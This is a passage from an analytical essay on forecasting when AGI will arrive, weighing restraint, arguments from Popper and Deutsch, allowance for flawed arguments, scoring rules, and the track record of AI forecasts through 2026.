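People could also slow the work down on purpose. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor"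 traits, and pause advanced AI development.

The letter and the bill show that continued effort is a choice, and that some of the people doing the work want governments to help control its speed. They are weaker evidence that the work will slow down, because the employees' request for tools to pace development implies that adequate ones don't yet exist, and an American law wouldn't by itself stop laboratories in other countries.

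Restraint can lower the probability of AGI by 2041 considerably, but the probability would be very small only if restraint were almost certain. If AGI would otherwise have a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, applying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 30% chance that regulation delays it too long would reduce that to 35%. To get from 50% to below 1% through restraint alone, a forecaster would have to be more than 98% sure that governments or companies would hold AGI back until after 2041.

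### From "one day" to a date

Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive one day can still give it any probability for the next fifteen years. Suppose three people share that certainty and think that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. The first gives even odds of AGI within ten years, the second within a hundred and the third within a thousand. Their probabilities for the next fifteen years are about 65%, 10% and 1%.

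In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or by about 2040. He thought the biggest obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His forecast is too old to be much use now, but he was consistent in expecting human-level AI eventually while doubting it would come soon.

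Bostrom observes that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. You may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but still be confident that she will have reached her destination after five hours. With AGI, even people who are sure it will be built don't know how long that will take.

Bouchard accepts that, barring catastrophe, everything will be solved eventually, and objects only to using this as a shortcut to forecasting when AGI will arrive. Bouchard argues that if forecasters may assume someone will work out how AI can learn from video, they may as well assume someone will work out how to build AGI, and choose any year they like, such as 2029, which Bouchard jokingly suggests as the traditional choice.

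Bouchard adds that people who rely on the general progress of science shouldn't have moved their AGI forecasts earlier because of the last ten years of AI. I think that is right, since the inevitability argument was just as good before ChatGPT as after it. Anyone whose forecast changed must have been relying on evidence about AI itself. But this point doesn't support Bouchard's claim that the probability of AGI within fifteen years is tiny.

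To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to estimate how fast research is progressing and how much work remains. The claim that knowledge keeps growing provides neither estimate. Bostrom notes that for most of human history, technology improved too slowly for anyone to notice.

METR's time horizons could be used for such a calculation. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months, the best models now have a 50% horizon of roughly 60 hours. Suppose AI counts as AGI when its horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours or, on a stricter view, a hundred working years.

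| Horizon that counts as AGI | Time to reach it, doubling every four months | Time to reach it, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 1.7 years | 10 years |
| One hundred working years | 3.9 years | 23 years |

If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, a target a hundred times longer would take only a little over two more years to reach. Slower growth matters much more, and combined with the longer target it would push AGI well past 2041. But nobody knows whether any time horizon on these tests would amount to AGI, and time horizons don't measure how long it will take to find a missing idea.

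## How confident a forecast about a discovery can be

Many of the estimates so far assume that a forecaster can estimate how long it will take to find a missing idea. Some thinkers deny that anyone can. If they are right, a probability of 0.1% for AGI is no better justified than one of 90%.

### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument against forecasting discoveries. The book attacks social theories that use supposed laws of history to predict what must come next. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces his outline of the argument, which begins with three steps.

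1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. We can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore can't predict the future course of human history.

The whole argument depends on step 2. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". As Mises Wire explains, anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it. Popper admitted that this fell short of a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he published that proof in 1982.

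He also said that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

David Deutsch, the physicist whom Bouchard cites, goes further. He distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, from prophecy, which is a claim to know what nobody can know yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, he gave Walker the example of a forecast of energy production made in 1900. It would have left out nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could supply energy. Even a forecaster who had somehow learned of nuclear power would have wrongly concluded that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn against it.

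Berry (2011) gives a smaller example in a review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the 1970s a friend of Deutsch's argued that colour television would divide society into those who could afford it and those who couldn't, because the red in the picture depended on a rare element, europium. The friend had not imagined liquid-crystal screens.

Deutsch's rule covers probabilities as well as dates. *The Unknowable Future*, by noah, quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. When Walker asked whether we should use base rates to estimate the risks to humanity, Deutsch answered "absolutely not". He made an exception for cases such as an asteroid from the asteroid belt, where the probability comes from physics. He also said that if he had ever written that people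 would solve a problem "within X years", he shouldn't have put it that way, because that was prophecy.

### An idea's content and its date

Popper's argument is convincing about what a discovery will contain, but much weaker about when some discovery will come. When you start a crossword, you can't predict what you will write for 14 across, because if you knew the answer you would already have solved it. But if you usually finish one Saturday crossword in three before lunch, you can give yourself a one in three chance of finishing this Saturday's by then.

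Deutsch could reply that discoveries, unlike crosswords, don't resemble each other. That is a good reason to distrust a precise figure. For example, the rate at which mathematicians had settled old conjectures was a poor guide to 2026, because AI had changed the rate. But the differences between discoveries don't make every date equally believable. Almost everyone thinks AGI is less likely to arrive tomorrow morning than at some time in the next fifteen years, and anyone who thinks so is already ranking probabilities.

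The novelist H. G. Wells once correctly guessed the year of a discovery without knowing how it would be made. In *The World Set Free*, published in 1914, a physicist learns how to release the energy of atoms in 1933. Wells got the year right by luck, but he had sound reasons to expect that somebody would succeed. He had read that radioactive elements contain enormous amounts of energy, and people had every reason to look for a way to use it.

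Anyone who follows Deutsch in rejecting such estimates has to reject all of them, including low ones. "90% by 2041" and "0.1% by 2032" are both probabilities of an outcome that depends on new knowledge. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign of its being imminent. This is consistent with rejecting all such estimates, because it doesn't commit him to a date or a probability.

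In the comments on the October 2025 post, Bouchard cites Deutsch's point that knowing future science is equivalent to creating it, and adds that nobody can say which new science is likely and that guessing at such probabilities is "nearly a pointless exercise". Yet in the post itself, Bouchard puts the probability of AGI by 2032 at significantly less than 0.1%, with "upwards of 95%" confidence in that figure. If nobody can say which discoveries are likely, Bouchard has no basis for giving AGI such a low probability.

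Bouchard's partial defence is that such numbers only convey an intuition, as when someone tells a friend that a first date was a 7 out of 10. The post also compares AGI by 2032 to Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, winning an American presidential election. If the number only conveys an intuition, "under 0.1%" means that Bouchard very strongly doubts AGI will arrive by then, which is reasonable to tell people. But then it can't settle a question that depends on whether the probability is 0.1% or 5%.

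### Moonshine, fifty years and a remote possibility

Experts have often been wrong about discoveries in their own fields. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and, by his own account, saw within weeks how atoms might be made to supply power. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction.

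Szilard's main idea had taken him weeks, but he didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits. A team led by Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942, nine years after Szilard had the idea.

Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, which was to fire protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. But he was wrong to conclude from the failure of this method that no other would be found. Someone who is sure that LLMs can't become AGI, and concludes that AGI must be far away, is reasoning the same way.

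Fermi was more careful. According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" early in 1939, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Fermi produced one less than four years later. His estimate may still have been reasonable, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The outcome would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 0.1%.

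In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. That summer, their glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. The following winter they tested wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and found that they had been relying on faulty figures. They flew in December 1903, and Wright said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He told the story seven years after the event, to an admiring audience, so he may have embellished it.

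Other problems have taken longer to solve than people expected. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Physicists already understood the reaction, which powers the sun. But an American laboratory did not get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel until December 2022, and the lasers drew far more energy from the grid than the reaction released.

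Experts can also misjudge which problem is hardest. Around 1920 the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that its youngest members might see one of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought nobody in the room would live to see the answer to a third question, about the number 2^√2. Mathematicians answered that question within about ten years, but didn't prove Fermat's theorem until the 1990s. VentureBeat reported an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 83 years after Hilbert's death.

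We can't use these stories to estimate how often a dismissed idea soon succeeds, because people remember them for their endings. Suppose that experts dismissed a hundred proposals in 1933 and that engineers had made five of them work ten years later. Books about failed predictions would include only those five, and a reader might conclude that ideas usually succeed soon after experts dismiss them. Someone who collected stories like Bhabha's would make the opposite mistake.

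A fair test needs a list of problems written before anyone knew which would be solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. Fifteen years later mathematicians had solved one of them. Seven problems are too few to give a reliable rate, and proving a theorem is different from building a technology. Still, if each problem had had a 0.1% chance of being solved in that time, the chance of at least one success would have been 0.7%. The fact that a problem is famous, difficult and unsolved is therefore not enough to justify giving it a 0.1% chance.

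### The chance that the argument is wrong

Rutherford could have checked his arithmetic all week without finding his mistake, because it was in an assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way of allowing for this. An expert who calculates the probability of an event is really giving its probability if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The probability of the event itself is

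P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

Here X is the event, and P(X | sound) is its probability if the argument is sound. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

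The correction matters most for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance may well be that small, but an argument about new physics can't establish this, because nobody can be nearly that sure the argument is correct.

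Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted. Most retractions result from honest error, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. A forecast of AGI relies on much less settled knowledge than giving the right dose of a drug does.

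On Bouchard's figures, the probability of AGI by 2032 is at most 0.1% if the argument is sound, and the chance that it is sound is about 95%. If we assume a 10% chance of AGI when the argument is unsound, the formula gives a total of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, six times the headline figure. The table gives the total for other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | 2% chance of AGI if it is | 10% chance of AGI if it is | 40% chance of AGI if it is |
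|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

If Bouchard is 95% confident in the argument, the total chance of AGI stays below 0.1% only if the chance is practically zero when the argument is right and under 2% when it is wrong. Davidson's central base rate gives about 1.9% for those seven years, which barely meets the second condition and leaves no room for anything learned about AI since 1956 to raise the figure. A 5% allowance for error also looks small, since one of Bouchard's supporting claims, that LLMs had produced no correct new idea, failed within a year.

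Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by dividing it into the background theory, the model built from that theory, and the calculation. All three must be good enough for the purpose. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay, the theory includes the view that AGI will need ordinary silicon chips, the model is the list of ten steps, and the calculation is the multiplication. Suppose the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance if the theory is right, and the calculation a 99% chance. The whole argument then has a 71% chance of being sound. If the chance of transformative AGI is 10% if the argument is unsound, the overall chance is about 3%, compared with the essay's estimate of 0.4%.

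Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for uncertainty within their steps, but a list of steps cannot account for the chance that the list itself is wrong. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT covers such mistakes with a separate allowance for model uncertainty.

If an argument implies a probability of 0.1%, doubting the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other figure we might believe without it is higher. Doubt could just as well lower an estimate in the middle of the range.

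The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of AGI by 2030, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of AGI is 30%. The overall probability is then about 85%. With the same doubts, an argument for 50% would give 46%. Model uncertainty therefore matters much more for estimates near 0% or 100% than for those in between.

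A tiny probability can still be reasonable if independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.25%. Someone who doubts that Jill Stein will become president can rely on opinion polls, past results and the long dominance of two parties, and a mistake about one of these wouldn't undermine the others. The reasons for expecting no AGI by 2032 are less independent. Most of them assume that LLMs are a dead end, so if that is wrong, many of them fail together.

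### What a wrong 0.1% costs

Forecasting contests use scoring rules to judge forecasters' probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Probability given to AGI | Penalty if AGI arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.6% | 5.1 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.05 |
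| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under the natural-log scoring rule, a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 5% scores 0.05 better if AGI doesn't arrive and 3.9 worse if it does. It would take about 78 of those gains to make up for one loss. Choosing 0.1% over 5% therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the probability is below about 1.3%.

Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe, so the scoring rule doesn't reward caution for its own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the heavy penalty for underestimates gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of a range. But a forecaster who thinks 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be right should report the average, 2.55%, which is about half the higher figure and about twenty-five times the lower one.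 Ord and colleagues recommend this same calculation, so the result isn't a distortion caused by the scoring.

Their complaint about overestimates is more serious. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, you would need around a hundred million forecasts from each. We will never have enough forecasts to tell whether the people who put AGI at 0.1% are better judges of such things than the people who put it at 1%, so we can only examine their reasons.

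### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability. It can come from past cases, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. It can come from a reliable theory, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government. Or it can come from a forecaster's judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

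Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence a 2022 tournament in which forecasters and AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the expert forecasters put it at 0.38% or less. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for companies. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and they don't count a guess as such a reason.

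Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor use words such as "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Rabi learned that "remote" meant ten per cent only because he asked. Numbers also make changes of mind visible. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

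That example shows the value of forecasts about events a few months away, on which news arrives daily, but it is weaker evidence for forecasts of a discovery fifteen years ahead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a better reply, comparing AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people cannot avoid choosing, and they often have only rough, disputed probabilities to go on.

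The timing of AGI is also somewhat easier to forecast than extinction, because forecasters can track test results, computing power and the pace of research, although none of these measures how far away a missing idea is. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Anyone who rejects a 10% estimate as too unreliable to justify a restriction can't then use a 0.1% estimate to justify ignoring the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would make sense across a range of estimates, and checking whether a policy does so requires stating the range.

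### Preparing for something unlikely

In his exchange with Bouchard, Byrnes objected to treating a low probability as a reason to do nothing. He compared it to putting a space heater next to the curtains because there is no guarantee that the house will burn down. He also wrote that it makes sense to work on preventing nuclear terrorism now, even though nobody is certain that any terrorist is trying to get a nuclear weapon. He thought a 10% or even 1% chance of a serious threat justified some work, and that in some circumstances a smaller chance would too. Rabi had made a similar point to Fermi in 1939, saying that a 10% chance is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

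Bouchard replied that the post was only about whether AGI would arrive by 2032. How early to prepare was a separate question, and it might be right to start now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away. Bouchard was more doubtful about what anyone could usefully do. AGI might come suddenly from deep learning, or slowly from simulated brains more than a century from now, and a measure that helped in one case might be useless or harmful in the other.

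That is a fair challenge to any particular plan. But Byrnes argued that waiting for a clearer picture is risky too, because nobody knows how long the preparations will take or how much time is left, and both may become clear only when it is too late. He guessed that a new paradigm might lead to AGI within two years of its first impressive results. He expected AGI somewhat later than 2032, and said his research on making it safe hardly depended on the date.

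Whether a precaution is worthwhile at a low probability depends on its cost and the damage it would prevent. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $500 million of damage if AGI arrived by 2032 is worth buying if the probability of that arrival is above 0.2%. It would not be worth buying at Bouchard's 0.1%, but at 0.6%, the figure after a modest allowance for error, its expected benefit would be three times its cost.

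## The record of confident forecasts about AI

A forecaster's allowance for error should depend partly on how often similar forecasts have been wrong. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself, but forecasters have made many predictions about smaller steps in AI, and a good number of the deadlines have passed.

### Olympiad gold at 2.3%

The tournament that produced the extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised also included questions about the near future. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predictions.

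By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
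| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. But all four results depended on LLMs improving quickly, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and one such surprise isn't enough to show bad calibration.

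The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The forecasters underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in equipment that has to be built, which is a reason for care with any definition of AGI that requires robots.

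### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI scored forecasts about 2025 from a very different group, 421 people who had answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they expected the best score to reach 40% by the end of the year, and it reached 40.7%. They forecast 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 73%, and 88% on a programming test, where it was 81%. Their largest benchmark error was in cybersecurity, where they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

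The forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected them later. This counts against using short-term accuracy to decide whose date for AGI to believe.

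### Eighteen months of underestimates

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and concluded that progress had been faster than he and nearly everyone else had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better.

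Some of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
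| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters), $225 billion (Todd) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd thinks one of his mistakes was treating every percentage point on a test as equally hard to gain. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had also guessed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier pace, but it didn't.

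The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advance, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

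Todd's review covers one period in which a single technology improved unusually fast, so the forecasting errors in it are no more independent of each other than those in the tournament. A review of 2026 to 2028 could show the opposite pattern if progress slowed. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

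Other confident forecasts have been wrong because they expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That was in effect a forecast of AGI by 1985.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, programs help read many kinds of scan, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors.

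Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and driverless taxis still run in only some cities.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By September 2025 AI was writing far less than 90% of code overall, although Amodei said the following month that many teams at Anthropic had reached that level. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the forecast was about code in general, and those companies are where it was most likely to come true.

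Amodei's error fits a pattern Todd found in AI company leaders' statements. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Their forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet. According to *The Case for AGI by 2030*, in January 2025 Amodei expected powerful AI in two to three years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. If such forecasts slip by the same factor of one to three, Hassabis's range becomes three to fifteen years, which ends in January 2040.

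Fifteen years may not be enough for AGI. Amodei was forecasting a skill that companies could measure and train, whereas Hinton and Musk were forecasting changes to whole occupations, which took much longer. AGI would have to do many whole jobs, including the parts that no benchmark covers.

### One or two per cent within ten years

Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 October 2018, contains one of the more careful low estimates. He argued against the view that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance at no more than 1–2%.

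His main reason was that if AGI were so close, ground-breaking results would be appearing all the time. He saw none comparable to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He accepted that progress might speed up later, but doubted that more interest and money could make it orders of magnitude faster. He also thought it implausible that AI would greatly accelerate research before it was highly intelligent.

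Baumann rejected the idea that ignorance justifies giving AGI a 10% chance within ten years. Someone who reasons that way might also give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. With twenty such independent events, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 88%. This is a good objection to a figure that rests on ignorance alone, but not to one derived from a base rate or from evidence about AI.

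His forecast period ends in October 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, his estimate will have scored slightly better than the 10% he opposed, but the outcome won't show that either figure was unreasonable. His reasoning has held up less well than his estimate. His example of a ground-breaking result was a program that played many games well after training on only one, and GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games comes fairly close. By his own test, someone answering the same question in 2026 should give a higher probability than he did in 2018.

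A reader called Matthew replied on Baumann's site that AGI had at least a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He predicted that AI would pass one benchmark after another, including school mathematics and writing that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. Seven months later he had lost confidence and thought AI was probably at least thirty years away, partly because he thought it would be more obvious if AGI were close. His benchmark predictions still came true.

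Baumann also cited the financial markets, where there was no sign that investors expected AGI. The journalist Dylan Matthews relied on a similar argument when he wrote a 2015 article dismissing people who worried about AI. He thought that banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing if the matter were serious. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says that he was wrong and that those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed. He isn't a neutral judge, because he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long taken the subject seriously. But he also mentions a counterexample, the Extropians, a group of futurists whose predictions often went badly wrong.

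### Forecasts that moved in 2026

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The project's members later pushed back their own forecasts. Around the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. They defined this as an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it to write software.

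In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved the two medians in the other direction, to the earlier dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. In August they reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

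In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than the rest of the group, gave even odds of one arriving before 2029. On 10 November the group concluded that one would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of the acceleration METR had found at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues admit that even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4%. Their simplest extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they haven't settled on why the model failed.

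Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, a group that searches the news for signs of global catastrophes and asks skilled forecasters about them, had also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development.

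Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind bears most directly on the argument from unsolved problems. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had argued since mid-2025 that an inability to learn on the job was holding models back. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030.

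Patel still doesn't consider continual learning solved. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he has changed his view of how fast researchers could remove such limits, which is the subject of premise 4. He thinks much of AI research, like mathematics, produces results that are easy to check. A researcher can measure how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. Many advances also combine existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

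Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that defining a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can raise its score on a bad one without becoming more capable. Patel answered that general improvements show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but also proved useful for writing and images. His answer is reasonable for methods that have already succeeded, but it doesn't show that progress toward every missing ability will be as easy to see while researchers are still looking for it.

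Many of the people who changed their minds in November were reacting to the same METR report, so their number is weaker evidence than it appears. Mowshowitz suspects that some were responding late to evidence that had been public for months.

A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent can't expect to revise them in a particular direction. Suppose you give AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and you will be at either 20% or 60% after reading a report due next week. The chance of the 60% result must be one in four, because 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. If you thought it more likely than that, you should already be above 30%. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to a later date, and in 2026 it moved it to an earlier one. That reversal is no sign of bad forecasting. Repeated surprises in the same direction are a worse sign, and Todd found them in most of the groups he reviewed.

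### Forecasters who stayed where they were

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the best-known sceptics of rapid AI progress, has long argued for later dates. Yet his median for full automation is 2040, which implies at least a 50% chance by the end of 2041. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a chance of about 20% that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 by speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone could sustain this feedback loop while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed.

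Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were drawing too much from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). He notes that METR looked only at AI research, while people who forecast later dates mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from work outside AI, which a faster laboratory can't produce by itself. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

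Lambert likewise expects rapid engineering progress but no change in the nature of the models. Mowshowitz did change his forecast, but by less than the AI Futures Project. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the normal expectation.

None of these positions implies a probability of AGI by 2041 close to one in a thousand. Tadepalli's argument is about 2027, so an obstacle that lasted only until 2035 would prove him right.

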